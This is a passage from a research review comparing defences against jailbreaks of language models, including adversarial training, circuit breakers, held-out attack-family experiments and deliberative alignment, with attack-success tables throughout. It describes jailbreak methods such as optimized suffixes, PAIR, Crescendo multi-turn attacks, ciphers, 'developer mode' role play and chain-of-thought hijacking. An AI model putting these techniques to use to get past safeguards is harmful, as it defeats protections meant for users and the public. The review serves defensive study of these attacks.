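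*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) argues that a search that changes a model's activations directly may find a failure even when nobody knows a prompt that causes it. Nobody can search all possible prompts, but the activations are a more compact summary of what a prompt means. The search can also reach states that no real prompt produces, so it should be a harder test than any attack made of words. It could still miss a real jailbreak, because researchers have to limit the size of the changes, and the jailbreak may move the activations further than that limit or in a direction that wasn't searched.

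### Disturbing the embeddings

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, kept most of R2D2's design but replaced the suffix with a small change to the embeddings of the request. They call the method CAT, for continuous adversarial training:

attack: choose δ, of size at most ε, to make p(harmful answer | x + δ) as large as possible

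training loss = −log p(refusal | x + δ) + log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(good answer | ordinary request)

Here x is the request's embeddings and δ is the disturbance. On the 7B models, ε was between 5% and 7.5% of the average size of an embedding. GCG has to try hundreds of token swaps at every step, but δ can change smoothly, so the gradient gives the direction to move it and ten steps are enough. CAT's whole training took 234,000 passes through the model, compared with 166 million for R2D2.

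A second version, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations in the training mix:

h = log [p(refusal | x + δ) / p₀(refusal | x)] − log [p(harmful answer | x + δ) / p₀(harmful answer | x)]

training loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

p₀ is the probability under the original model, without any disturbance. With β at 0.25, the loss is lowest when h is 2. At that point, the odds of a refusal over the harmful answer are about 7.4 times what they were originally, even under attack. Going beyond 2 raises the loss again, which discourages the model from drifting towards refusing everything.

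The table shows the effect of CAT on 40 HarmBench requests. The third attack fills the prompt with 64 examples of compliance, much like a many-shot attack.

| Before → after CAT | GCG suffixes (%) | PAIR (%) | 64 examples (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 | 42 → 0 | 100 → 100 | 5.8 → 4.6 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 25 → 5 | 40 → 40 | 85 → 0 | 97.5 → 65 | 8.1 → 7.4 |
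| Mistral 7B | 87.5 → 17.5 | 90 → 77.5 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 100 | 6.7 → 5.8 |
| Zephyr 7B | 75 → 5 | 87.5 → 10 | 97.5 → 0 | 100 → 99 | 7.3 → 5.5 |

GCG lost at least 80% of its success on every model, and the prompts with 64 examples stopped working altogether. This is surprising because CAT's training examples were at most 256 tokens long. Damage to the models may explain part of it, since some of the output was so far from normal language that Xhonneux and colleagues had to score this attack by hand instead of using their classifier. PAIR lost 89% of its success on Zephyr, 14% on Mistral and nothing on Phi-3-Mini. CAPO, however, stopped PAIR completely on Phi-3-Mini, so the choice of loss matters as well as the disturbance.

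Xhonneux and colleagues also ran the kind of control missing for R2D2, training Gemma and Phi-3-Mini with a similar loss but no disturbances. GCG's success rate changed by only 2.5 points, falling on one model and rising on the other. These models' protection against suffixes therefore seems to come from the disturbances.

Some of the drawbacks appear only when the model runs in its normal chat format. In that format, Zephyr refused none of 5,700 MMLU questions before CAT and 217 after it. R2D2 refused 308.

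### Disturbing the layers in between

Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the disturbance further inside the model. If f is the part of the model below the chosen layer and g is the part above it, then Casper and colleagues' objective is:

training loss = the largest value of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) for any δ of size at most ε

L measures how far the output is from the desired answer y. The experiments did not include jailbreaks. For an image classifier tested on 18 held-out kinds of attack, LAT balanced accuracy and robustness much better than disturbing the pixels did. Disturbing the pixels often made the classifier more vulnerable to these attacks. For a text classifier tested on attacks written by people, LAT's advantage was only about 1%.

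Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, applied the method to jailbreaks. Casper and colleagues' search looks for any disturbance that spoils the desired answer, while this version looks for one that produces a particular harmful answer. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) writes it as a single formula:

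minimize over the weights, and maximize over δ: L(g(f(x) + δ), refusal) − L(g(f(x) + δ), harmful answer)

Sheshadri and colleagues disturbed four layers at once, only at the positions of the request. They disturbed the embeddings as well. For Llama 3 8B, they also report results for a version given only refusal training, which used the same kind of harmful requests but no disturbances.

| Llama 3 8B (%) | Original | Refusal training alone | With disturbances |
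|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG suffixes | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot combined with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |
| MMLU | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |

Most of the protection here came from refusal training on plain requests, which cut the success of GCG and of the many-shot attack by 80% although it included neither. Adding the disturbances removed most of the remaining success. In Xhonneux and colleagues' control, by contrast, training without disturbances gave no protection against GCG. The difference could be due to Llama 3's extensive prior safety training or to the different losses the two teams used.

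PAIR is the only attack in the table for which the disturbances were essential. But the rates are low, and Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the answers their judge flagged as harmful were not harmful.

*MixAT* compares the two methods on the same 40 requests and includes persuasion attacks, which neither original study tested. The LAT column shows results for a model that LAT's developers released.

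| Llama 3 8B (%) | Undefended | CAT | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffixes | 47.5 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| Persuasion | 45.0 | 30.0 | 22.5 |
| TAP | 47.5 | 47.5 | 10.0 |
| PAIR | 67.5 | 70.0 | 20.0 |
| At least one attack succeeded | 90.0 | 82.5 | 40.0 |
| Harmless XSTest requests answered | 98.0 | 48.4 | 63.6 |

Like R2D2 in the original HarmBench tests, CAT protects well against suffixes but poorly against attacks that rewrite the request. This is probably because a small change to the embeddings is more like a suffix than a new way of asking. Disturbing the later layers worked better against rewriting, as Casper and colleagues' argument predicts. But when *MixAT* trained its own LAT model with the public code, at least one attack succeeded on 67.5% of requests instead of 40%, so the method may depend a good deal on careful tuning.

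Over-refusal also looks much worse in this test. The released model refused more than a third of the XSTest requests, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues' model answered nearly all of their harmless requests, which resembled the training requests in style.

### Circuit breakers

The methods above still teach a model to refuse. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that refusal training leaves the model able to write the harmful answer once an attack gets past the refusal. Their circuit breakers instead change the activations that occur while the model writes harmful text, so that it produces gibberish. Because these activations occur as the model writes the answer, the method shouldn't depend on which attack was used.

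rerouting loss = max(0, cos(a, b)) on harmful answers

retain loss = distance between a and b on ordinary text

total loss = α(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α(t/2T) × retain loss

Here a and b are the activations of the original and the retrained model on the same text. Their cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, so the rerouting loss reaches zero once b has no component along a. T is the total number of training steps and t is the current step. The rerouting loss has all the weight at the start, and the two losses have equal weight at the end.

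An already safe model would refuse most harmful requests without producing the activations that the training needs to change. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests from many examples and kept only the harmful answers. They did not train on generated attacks like those R2D2 uses, so every attack family in the table was held out from training.

| Before → after circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
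|---|---|---|
| Direct request (%) | 12.4 → 1.2 | 57.8 → 4.9 |
| GCG suffixes (%) | 44.5 → 2.5 | 88.7 → 11.2 |
| PAIR (%) | 18.7 → 7.5 | 69.5 → 23.3 |
| TAP, with prompts found on another model (%) | 17.4 → 2.1 | 85.8 → 17.5 |
| Human-written jailbreaks (%) | 8.3 → 0.0 | 77.4 → 6.8 |
| Translated requests (%) | 19.3 → 3.5 | 34.1 → 7.3 |
| Harmless requests refused (%) | 2.2 → 6.2 | 2.0 → 3.4 |
| MT-Bench score | 8.05 → 8.00 | 7.60 → 7.53 |

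Every attack lost at least 60% of its success on both models, with little increase in over-refusal or loss of ability. This is close to what we would expect if the models had acquired a general resistance to giving harmful answers. But the table includes no persuasion, many-shot or multi-turn attacks, and Zou and colleagues say they focused on single-turn conversations.

Circuit breakers also need to be trained on a varied set of harmful answers, though they don't require a list of attacks. Zou and colleagues trained a separate model on each of six categories of harmful answers, and each model was most robust on its own category. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, gave more protection on the other categories than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime.

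### Human conversations and stronger searches

Within months, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested these defences against experienced human testers. For each of 240 HarmBench requests, a tester had up to 30 minutes to talk the model into a harmful answer, and a second or third tester sometimes tried afterwards. The defended models were all versions of Llama 3 8B, including Cygnet, a commercial model that combines circuit breakers with other methods.

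| Attack success rate (%) | Human testers | At least one of six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7 | 8.3 |
| LAT | 75.4 | 10.0 |
| Cygnet | 70.4 | 0.0 (Zou and colleagues' tests) |

The automated attacks used a single message, while about 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn. People and programs differ in more than the number of turns, so this doesn't establish that protection failed to carry over to multi-turn attacks. The testers could invent new tactics as they went, and some tactics that worked, such as disguising the harmful content, don't need a long conversation. Li and colleagues also did not have the testers attack the undefended Llama 3, so we can't calculate a relative reduction. If the testers would have succeeded on nearly every request against that model, circuit breakers cut their success by almost half.

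The automated results also predicted the human ones poorly. Cygnet had resisted every automated text-based attack in Zou and colleagues' tests, yet the human testers succeeded against it more often than against plain circuit breakers.

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) compares Llama 3 with and without circuit breakers under Crescendo, an automated multi-turn attack. The researchers ran Crescendo 20 times on each of ten requests. It succeeded 54.2% of the time against the model with circuit breakers, only slightly less often than against the original. Circuit breakers gave almost no protection against this attack, although single-turn attacks succeeded only 3.8% of the time on average in Zou and colleagues' tests. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1, training on harmful multi-turn conversations cut Crescendo's success by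 more than half. Ten requests is a small sample, but circuit breakers seem to fail against multi-turn attacks in general.

Circuit breakers are much weaker against suffix attacks than tests with GCG suggested. GCG looks only for suffixes that make the model begin its answer agreeably, whereas *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) searches for suffixes that make the model's own answers more harmful on average. This search is better suited to attacking circuit breakers, which let an answer begin and then interrupt it. It raised GCG's success rate against the Llama 3 circuit breakers from 2% to 23%, and to 50% in a further test on some of the requests. Most attacks on the full set of requests still failed.

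An attacker who has the model's weights can optimize the input embeddings directly instead of choosing words. Zou and colleagues tried this and succeeded on only 9.6% of requests to Llama 3 and 15.7% of requests to Mistral. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) raised these rates to 51.7% and 57.2% by changing the optimizer and the starting text. When they also collected 20 answers per request and counted a success if any was harmful, both rates rose to 100%.

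This is weaker evidence against circuit breakers than it may seem, because the same attack succeeded on every request to three ordinary models, and Schwinn and Geisler consider the attack unrealistic against a company that keeps its weights private. The result mainly shows that the first test was too weak. CAT's protection is also limited, because Xhonneux and colleagues found that disturbances of unlimited size broke all their models too.

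Li and colleagues' testers also complained about the defences. One reported that the answer to a harmless medical question could turn into gibberish as soon as it mentioned disease. Another said they would look for an alternative rather than use any of the defended models. These are impressions, but they suggest that a refusal rate of 6.2% may understate how annoying circuit breakers are in a real conversation.

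### Widening the training data

One way to fix this is to combine disturbances with more varied prompts, as *MixAT* does with persuasive paraphrases. Applying the disturbances to the paraphrases worked better than alternating between the two. On Llama 3 8B, at least one attack succeeded on 25% of requests after combined training, compared with 37.5% after alternating training. However, the model with combined training answered only 40% of the harmless XSTest requests.

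*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) explains why training against disturbances alone leaves gaps. A model can fail because training missed the worst disturbance near a known prompt, or because the known prompts cover too little of what people write. Searching for disturbances within a small distance of each prompt addresses only the first problem. For example, a request reworded in the past tense is ordinary language, but it may lie well outside that distance.

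They tested this with a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text. They gave it a harmful answer and had it write prompts that might naturally lead to that answer. They also tried Best-of-N, which sends many randomly altered copies of a request.

| Llama 3 8B (%) | Undefended | CAT | LAT | Circuit breakers | *MixAT* with GCG | Hu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
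| GCG suffixes | 39 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| PAIR | 30 | 13 | 15 | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Best-of-N | 99 | 0 | 0 | 56 | 2 | 0 |
| Prompts from the diffusion model | 98 | 88 | 94 | 92 | 77 | 32 |
| Harmless XSTest requests answered | 66 | 46 | 44 | 67 | 46 | 46 |

The first three defences cut the success of the diffusion model's prompts by only 4% to 10%. They may have helped more than this, because the attack gets many tries per request, but an attacker would still have got a harmful answer to nearly every request. The good score on harmless requests can't be fairly compared with the other defences' scores, because Zou and colleagues had included XSTest in the circuit breakers' training.

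Hu and colleagues' method applies CAT to prompts that the diffusion model wrote, so the 32% in the last column reflects protection against a family the model had trained on, not cross-family transfer. A version trained on the same prompts without disturbances is more informative. It reduced the success rate of the diffusion model's prompts to 23%, but Best-of-N still succeeded on 88% of requests and GCG on 20%. CAT, by contrast, stopped Best-of-N but hardly affected the natural prompts. Resisting small changes to a known request and recognizing a new way of asking seem to be largely separate skills.

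*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why training on disturbed embeddings protects against attacks made of words. But the attacks in its theory change the end of the prompt, as suffixes do, and the experiments already showed strong transfer to attacks of that kind.

As Hu and colleagues raised the number of different natural prompts used in training for each request from 1 to 16, the success rate of the diffusion model's attack fell from 54% to 22%, with little change in over-refusal. More effective prompts also gave better protection. At the same level of over-refusal, training on the 16 most effective of 1,000 candidates stopped the attack on 78% of requests, compared with 39% for the 16 least effective.

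The harmful answers used in training may also be too narrow. Sheshadri and colleagues took all of theirs from Zephyr, which mostly does what the user asks. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) points out that real jailbreaks also produce harmful answers in the form of role play, hypothetical scenarios or code. Its search therefore disturbs the activations without aiming at any particular harmful answer, and the paper reports that this exposes the model to a wider range of harmful behaviour during training.

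## Experiments that leave whole attack families out of training

Developers who know of several kinds of jailbreak usually train a model against all of them together, so the important test is how well the model resists kinds invented later. Researchers can simulate this by training on some attack families and testing on others.

### What the comparison needs

A good version of this experiment compares three models that differ only in their training data. The first learns from harmless conversations alone. The second also learns to refuse plain harmful requests, and the third learns to refuse harmful requests that use known jailbreaks. The researchers then test all three on a family of jailbreaks left out of training.

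Suppose the held-out attack succeeds on 60% of requests to the first model, 40% to the second and 30% to the third. The relative reduction from the first model to the third is 50%. But most of that came from learning to refuse harmful requests at all, since the second model never saw a jailbreak either. What the jailbreak examples added is:

contribution of jailbreak examples = 1 − (success rate after jailbreak training / success rate after plain training)

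Here the contribution is 1 − 30/40, or 25%. If the contribution is close to zero, the developer didn't need to collect any jailbreaks. Mazeika and colleagues' test of R2D2 did not include the second model.

### Training on role play and testing on everything else

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment close to this design in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 base models, which had no safety training, on 10,000 harmless requests and 500 harmful ones. They wrapped the harmful requests in hand-written jailbreaks, most of which ask the model to play a role or to enter an unrestricted "developer mode". They then tested the models on 50 other jailbreak prompts, with 20 harmful questions each. Of these prompts, 29 belong to types absent from the training data.

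The table gives attack success rates in percent for the 13-billion-parameter model. The first and last rows weight each type by its number of prompts.

| Type of attack | Prompts | No safety training | Ordinary refusal training | Goal prioritization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role play and developer mode (in training) | 21 | 91.9 | 11.2 | 5.7 |
| Automatically generated prompts | 10 | 75.5 | 16.5 | 6.5 |
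| Restricted wording or harmless-looking format | 8 | 65.6 | 48.8 | 13.1 |
| Optimized suffixes | 4 | 65.0 | 43.8 | 6.3 |
| Encoded or altered text | 4 | 20.0 | 12.5 | 3.8 |
| Combinations | 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All held-out types | 29 | 55.9 | 26.9 | 7.2 |

Ordinary refusal training cut the success of new role-play prompts by 88% and of the held-out types by 52% overall. Among the held-out types, success fell by 78% for automatically generated prompts. A program makes these from hand-written prompts, so many of them probably resemble the training prompts. Success fell by only 33% for suffixes and 26% for prompts that restrict the model's wording or hide the request in a harmless-looking format. The fading hypothesis predicts this pattern, although no held-out type has more than ten prompts.

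Zhang and colleagues' own method is based on a version of the competing-objectives account. They argue that jailbreaks work because models never learn whether safety or helpfulness comes first. In their training, each harmful request appears twice. One copy pairs an instruction to put safety first with a refusal, and the other pairs an instruction to put helpfulness first with a harmful answer. The model therefore has to use the instruction, which it could ignore if every example put safety first. Once the model is in use, the developer adds the safety-first instruction to every request.

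This lowered the success rate of the held-out attack types to 7.2%, from 26.9% with ordinary refusal training. Compared with the model without safety training, attacks succeeded 94% less often for the types used in training and 87% less often for the held-out types. A gap this small is close to what a general disposition to refuse would produce. But the result combines the effects of the training and the instruction, and much of the advantage on held-out types disappeared when the model no longer wrote out its reasoning first.

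An instruction can make jailbreaks much less successful without any training. Zhang and colleagues also told ChatGPT to put safety first and gave it two worked examples, and the average success rate of the 50 prompts fell from 66.4% to 3.6%. No type of attack succeeded more than 5.5% of the time. An ordinary reminder to be safe reduced the average only to 28.1%. These results support the idea that clearly telling a model to put safety first helps against many attacks at once, though the two examples also helped. The effect was much weaker on Vicuna 7B, a small open model, where the average fell from 57.8% to 35.0%.

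### Whether the jailbreak examples added anything

Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with plain harmful requests and no jailbreaks. The attack success rates below are for the 13-billion-parameter model on all 50 test prompts. Without any safety training, the rate was 71.0%.

| Harmful examples in training | Ordinary refusal training | Goal prioritization |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 56.8% | 34.0% |
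| Requests wrapped in jailbreaks | 20.3% | 6.6% |

Goal prioritization helped even when the model was trained without jailbreaks, but both methods worked far better when the training included them. Ordinary refusal training on plain requests cut the attacks' success rate by only a fifth.

These totals include the 21 role-play prompts, so they overstate how much the jailbreak examples helped against unfamiliar types. The published figures give only a range for that effect. If plain training made neither group of attacks more successful, the held-out types must have worked between 31% and 56% of the time after it, compared with 26.9% after ordinary training on jailbreaks. The jailbreak examples would therefore have cut the held-out types' success rate by between 14% and 52%.

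*AttentionSwitch* has a cleaner comparison and reaches a very different result. Its method leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts a fifth of the attention heads. While the model reads a prompt, each selected head's output is multiplied by:

multiplier = exp(log 5 × tanh(s))

The score s depends on the head's query at that point in the text. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the multiplier can scale a head to between a fifth and five times its normal strength. Training uses just 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts to select the heads and fit the function that computes their scores.

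The researchers trained four versions of each of five chat models with 7 to 27 billion parameters: one on plain requests, one on human-written jailbreaks, one on GCG suffixes, and one on equal numbers of all three. The test had 235 harmful prompts for each of nine attacks: the three kinds used in training, PAIR, and five other methods that optimize strings of tokens. The table averages results across the five models and counts every prompt that a model did not reject as a successful attack.

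| Attack success rate (%) | Undefended | Plain requests only | Human-written only | GCG only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 9.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 42.8 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 6.3 | 11.3 |
| GCG suffixes | 30.5 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Five other optimized attacks | 25.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| PAIR | 51.1 | 6.2 | 1.5 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Average of all nine | 28.8 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
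| Harmless XSTest requests refused | 8.6 | 10.3 | 11.1 | 11.4 | 10.1 |

The version trained on plain requests rejected 96.44% of the attacks, and the version trained on all three kinds rejected 96.58%. By the formula above, replacing two thirds of the plain requests with jailbreaks contributed about 4%. Over-refusal explains little of the protection, because it was near 10% after training, compared with 8.6% in the undefended models.

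The versions trained on a single attack family are more informative than the one trained on a mixture. Training on human-written jailbreaks cut PAIR's success rate by about three quarters compared with training on plain requests, while training on GCG suffixes raised it slightly. Training on readable jailbreaks seems to help against other readable jailbreaks.

Surprisingly, human-written jailbreaks succeeded twice as often after training on the mixture as after training on plain requests alone. The mixture included only five such jailbreaks, so the result may depend on which five. With training sets this small, the difference between 96.44% and 96.58% means very little.

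Six of the nine attacks are optimized strings, and none are encoded, many-shot or multi-turn, so the average may look better than it would in a more varied test. The attacks also succeeded much more often when the researchers optimized them against the defended models. Against the models trained on plain requests, GCG's success rate rose from 4.4% to 11.1% and PAIR's from 6.2% to 18.5%. Both rates were still 64% lower than against the undefended models. On Llama 3.1 8B, though, the training reduced PAIR's success rate only from 28.5% to 21.7%.

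Models given ordinary fine-tuning on the 30 mixed examples rejected 96.1% of the attacks in the main test, about as many as with *AttentionSwitch*. But they gave helpful answers to only 25% of ordinary harmless requests, which made fine-tuning the worse defence despite its similar results on held-out attacks.

### Why plain requests worked so much better in one study

Differences between the starting models probably explain much of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues began with base models that had not learned to refuse. The five chat models in *AttentionSwitch* already rejected about 90% of plain harmful requests, and their training examples copied refusals that each model already gave. Fifteen prompts may be enough to strengthen a tendency to refuse that earlier training created, but they are unlikely to teach a model what counts as harmful.

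Earlier results fit this explanation. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, refusal training on plain requests sharply reduced the success of suffix attacks on Llama 3, which Meta had already given extensive safety training. If the explanation is right, a developer's first jailbreak examples may add a lot of protection, while later ones add less because plain requests can activate what the model has already learned. Testing the explanation would require running the same method on a base model and on the chat model built from it.

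Training on plain harmful requests gives limited protection against jailbreaks, even to models that start with some training. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on such requests together with reasoning about safety. This made several attacks that were not in the training data less successful, including past-tense requests and attacks that write the beginning of the model's answer for it. It helped less on WildJailbreak, a dataset that combines tactics from real users' jailbreaks. Training on all of a larger safety dataset, which added more plain requests, gave about the same result, so the paper suggests that training also needs jailbreak examples.

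Finished models show a similar weakness when the format of a task changes. *SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024) tested 13 models on 1,442 harmful requests. Most did well when answering the requests directly, but worse when choosing between a harmful and a harmless answer or judging whether an existing answer was safe. A model can therefore refuse a request without reliably recognizing a harmful answer to it. Poor judging is less serious than a jailbreak, however, because choosing the wrong option gives nobody new harmful information.

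Mou and colleagues also varied the surrounding prompt. Adding three examples of ordinary tasks from a general training set could make a model more likely to answer a harmful request. This resembles Kim and colleagues' finding that harmless dialogues can make a many-shot prompt more effective. Giving the model a role, such as assistant or expert, helped it resist jailbreaks. But Mou and colleagues did not control the models' training data, so we can't tell from their results which training examples would have fixed the weakness.

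### More kinds of attack or more examples

Adding another kind of jailbreak to the training set usually also makes the set larger. If protection improves, the reason may be the extra variety or simply the extra data.

*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) trained one version of a model on 63,000 WildJailbreak examples and another on about 80,000 examples that also included PAIR, persuasion and GPTFuzzer, which generates new prompts from hand-written ones. The second version was better at resisting two attacks absent from both sets, TAP and ReNeLLM. The improvement on TAP is unsurprising because TAP is very similar to PAIR. ReNeLLM is a better test because it hides a request inside a task such as completing a table or a piece of code. But the second version also had about a quarter more training data, which may account for some of the improvement.

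A fairer comparison keeps the requests the same and changes only their disguises. Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) did this in *TRIDENT* with six methods, including ciphers, translation into less common languages, code and the past tense. They generated a varied set of harmful requests and rewrote each one with all six methods. If a randomly chosen version got past Llama 3.1 8B, it replaced the original request. The model trained on a mix of disguises was safer than any model trained on only one kind.

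This is evidence that variety helps apart from the amount of data, but it is weaker evidence about held-out families, because the benchmarks include general collections of harmful requests such as HarmBench and AdvBench. Training on varied disguises may improve a model's scores on these by teaching it to recognize harm more reliably, without making it resistant to a new kind of attack. Wu and colleagues also kept disguises that had already worked on the same type of model they were training. Some of the benefit may come from using effective attacks, which Hu and colleagues found to be better training examples than ineffective ones.

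Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, kept the training and test attacks further apart. They trained on 11 styles of attack and tested on nine others, with different subjects. The training styles included poems, code and the past tense. The test styles included the two that had obtained the most harmful answers from the original models.

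One experiment used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. Each rejected answer was a harmful one that the model itself had given, and the preferred answer was a safe one from a different model. Training on about 2,000 examples cut the attack success rate by 10 to 30 percentage points on Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, and even the most successful attack style then worked only about 5% of the time. Training cost about $3 for a model with 8 billion parameters and $20 for one with 72 billion.

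Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues varied the number of attack styles in training and found that the amount of data mattered more than the variety. This seems to contradict Wu and colleagues, but the two studies vary different things. Many of Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues' styles are fixed templates around a request, so adding another may teach the model little that is new, whereas ciphers and rare languages change the request much more. Their test styles are also closer to the training styles than the split suggests, since variants of ReNeLLM appear in both.

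The number of styles is therefore a poor measure of variety. In Yun and colleagues' experiment, the same number of prompts gave very different levels of protection depending on which attacker they came from. A developer probably gains most from examples unlike those already in the training set. Once the set covers a style, more examples of it may help more than another template that works in the same way. None of these studies quite runs a direct test, which would vary the number of examples and the number of families separately, for example by training on 500 and 5,000 examples from one, four and ten families and testing every model on the same held-out families.

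The scoring method also limits what we can conclude from low success rates. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found that Llama Guard, the model that scored the answers, agreed with human raters 78% of the time when the raters were sure, which is about as often as the raters agreed with each other. Small differences between training sets could easily reflect how Llama Guard scores borderline answers.

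### Blocking variants of an attack after seeing it once

Peng and colleagues assume that some new attacks will get through, and measure how quickly a developer can block them. They chose six attack strategies, including PAIR, many-shot prompts, Crescendo and ciphers. The defender sees one or more successful prompts from each strategy. A language model then writes 1,000 imitations of each strategy aimed at other harmful requests, and the defence learns from both the imitations and the original prompts.

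Their best defence trains a separate filter that reads each prompt before the chatbot does. After training on one example of each attack strategy, the filter cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6% on average, and that of unseen variants by 93.6%. The protected models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. This is very strong transfer from a single example per strategy, but it is transfer within attack families, and it comes from the filter rather than the chatbot's own refusals.

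Much of the protection came from the imitations. When the training set contained only the original examples, repeated to fill it, attacks and their variants still succeeded about 12% of the time. With 1,000 attempted imitations of each strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3%, even though many of the imitations were poor copies and some lost the harmful request altogether. Developers may therefore be able to get much of the benefit of varied training data without waiting for attackers to supply it.

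How a defence recognizes an attack also affects how well it protects against variants. Another defence searched for character patterns found in the known prompts. Given one example per strategy, it reduced the success of the same attacks more than fifteenfold, but its protection weakened much more on the variants than the trained filter's did. Both defences could pass a test that used only the original attack.

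Peng and colleagues adjusted the filter to keep the refusal rate on its training data unchanged, and it raised refusals only slightly on a test set of real conversations. However, the harmless training examples came from the same collection, which its creators had filtered for inappropriate content. Harmless questions that sound dangerous would be a harder test.

The filter was also trained on all six strategies together, so the experiment can't show whether training on one helped against another. For instance, the filter's success against harmful requests in Morse code could come from the other ciphers in its training data. Leaving every cipher out of training, and then every multi-turn attack, would test transfer between families.

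Even if a filter adapts quickly, the developer first has to discover the attack. Peng and colleagues point out that this delay may be acceptable when each harmful answer does little damage or when an attacker needs many answers. It is much less acceptable if a single answer could cause serious harm.

### Combining known techniques

An attacker who can't find a new technique can combine old ones, and several of Peng and colleagues' variants are such combinations. One uses Crescendo with the user's messages encoded, and another adds misspellings and translated words to PAIR's prompts. The filter's average result suggests that training on separate techniques can protect against some combinations of them.

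A model's own refusals may be less reliable. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* reports that gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, mostly resisted attack techniques used individually, but combining them raised attack success from 14.3% to 71.4%. However, these rates count harm categories, so the rise is from one category in seven to five.

Zhang and colleagues also tested three prompts that combine an attack written in words with encoded or altered text. These prompts always failed on the fine-tuned Llama 2 models that had no safety training, perhaps because those models could not decode the requests. Safety training therefore could not lower the success rate further. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to these prompts 27% of the time, but none in 60 attempts after the researchers added the safety-first instruction and its two examples. The instruction also remained fairly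 effective on ChatGPT against attacks that told the model to reverse its priorities, with the average success rate rising from 3.6% to 7.8%.

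## Training models to reason about a request before answering

Zhang and colleagues' safety-first training worked less well on unfamiliar attacks when the model no longer wrote out its reasoning before answering. Reasoning models always write out this reasoning, called a chain of thought, which users usually don't see. It lets a model work out what the user wants from a disguised request before it answers. If developers can train a model to use this step to check whether it should help, the check might protect it against many kinds of disguise.

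### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which describes how the company trained its o1 models, gives two reasons why ordinary safety training leaves gaps. Models have to answer at once, however complicated the request. They also have to infer the rules from labelled examples instead of reading them directly.

OpenAI's training has four steps. First, OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. Second, it gives this model a set of prompts, each with the relevant part of the safety policy, and collects the model's reasoning and answers. A second model, which is also given the policy, filters out the poor responses, and OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompts. Third, OpenAI fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples. Their reasoning refers to rules that are no longer in the prompt, so the model has to learn the rules to reproduce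 the reasoning. Fourth, reinforcement learning rewards the model for answers that a grader with access to the policy rates highly.

OpenAI illustrates the result with a ROT13-encoded request for payment methods that the police can't trace. In its chain of thought, the o1 model decodes the request, infers that the user wants to evade the police and reviews the policy, then refuses. Decoding requests before answering may be why some reasoning models resist encoded requests that their safety training didn't include.

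OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on jailbreaks from the standard test set StrongREJECT and on harmless requests from XSTest. The o1 model resisted more jailbreaks than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests, so over-refusal can't explain its advantage. OpenAI also reports that the training generalizes strongly to safety scenarios unlike those it covered. But o1 differs from GPT-4o in much more than its safety training, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the advantage comes from learning the policy and how much from better reasoning.

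The attacks may also have been too easy. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that people had designed these jailbreaks for models that don't reason about a policy, and he expects new ones to target the chain of thought. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) mentions one such attack, H-CoT, which hijacks a model's safety reasoning to get past its refusals.

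### The same requests with and without reasoning

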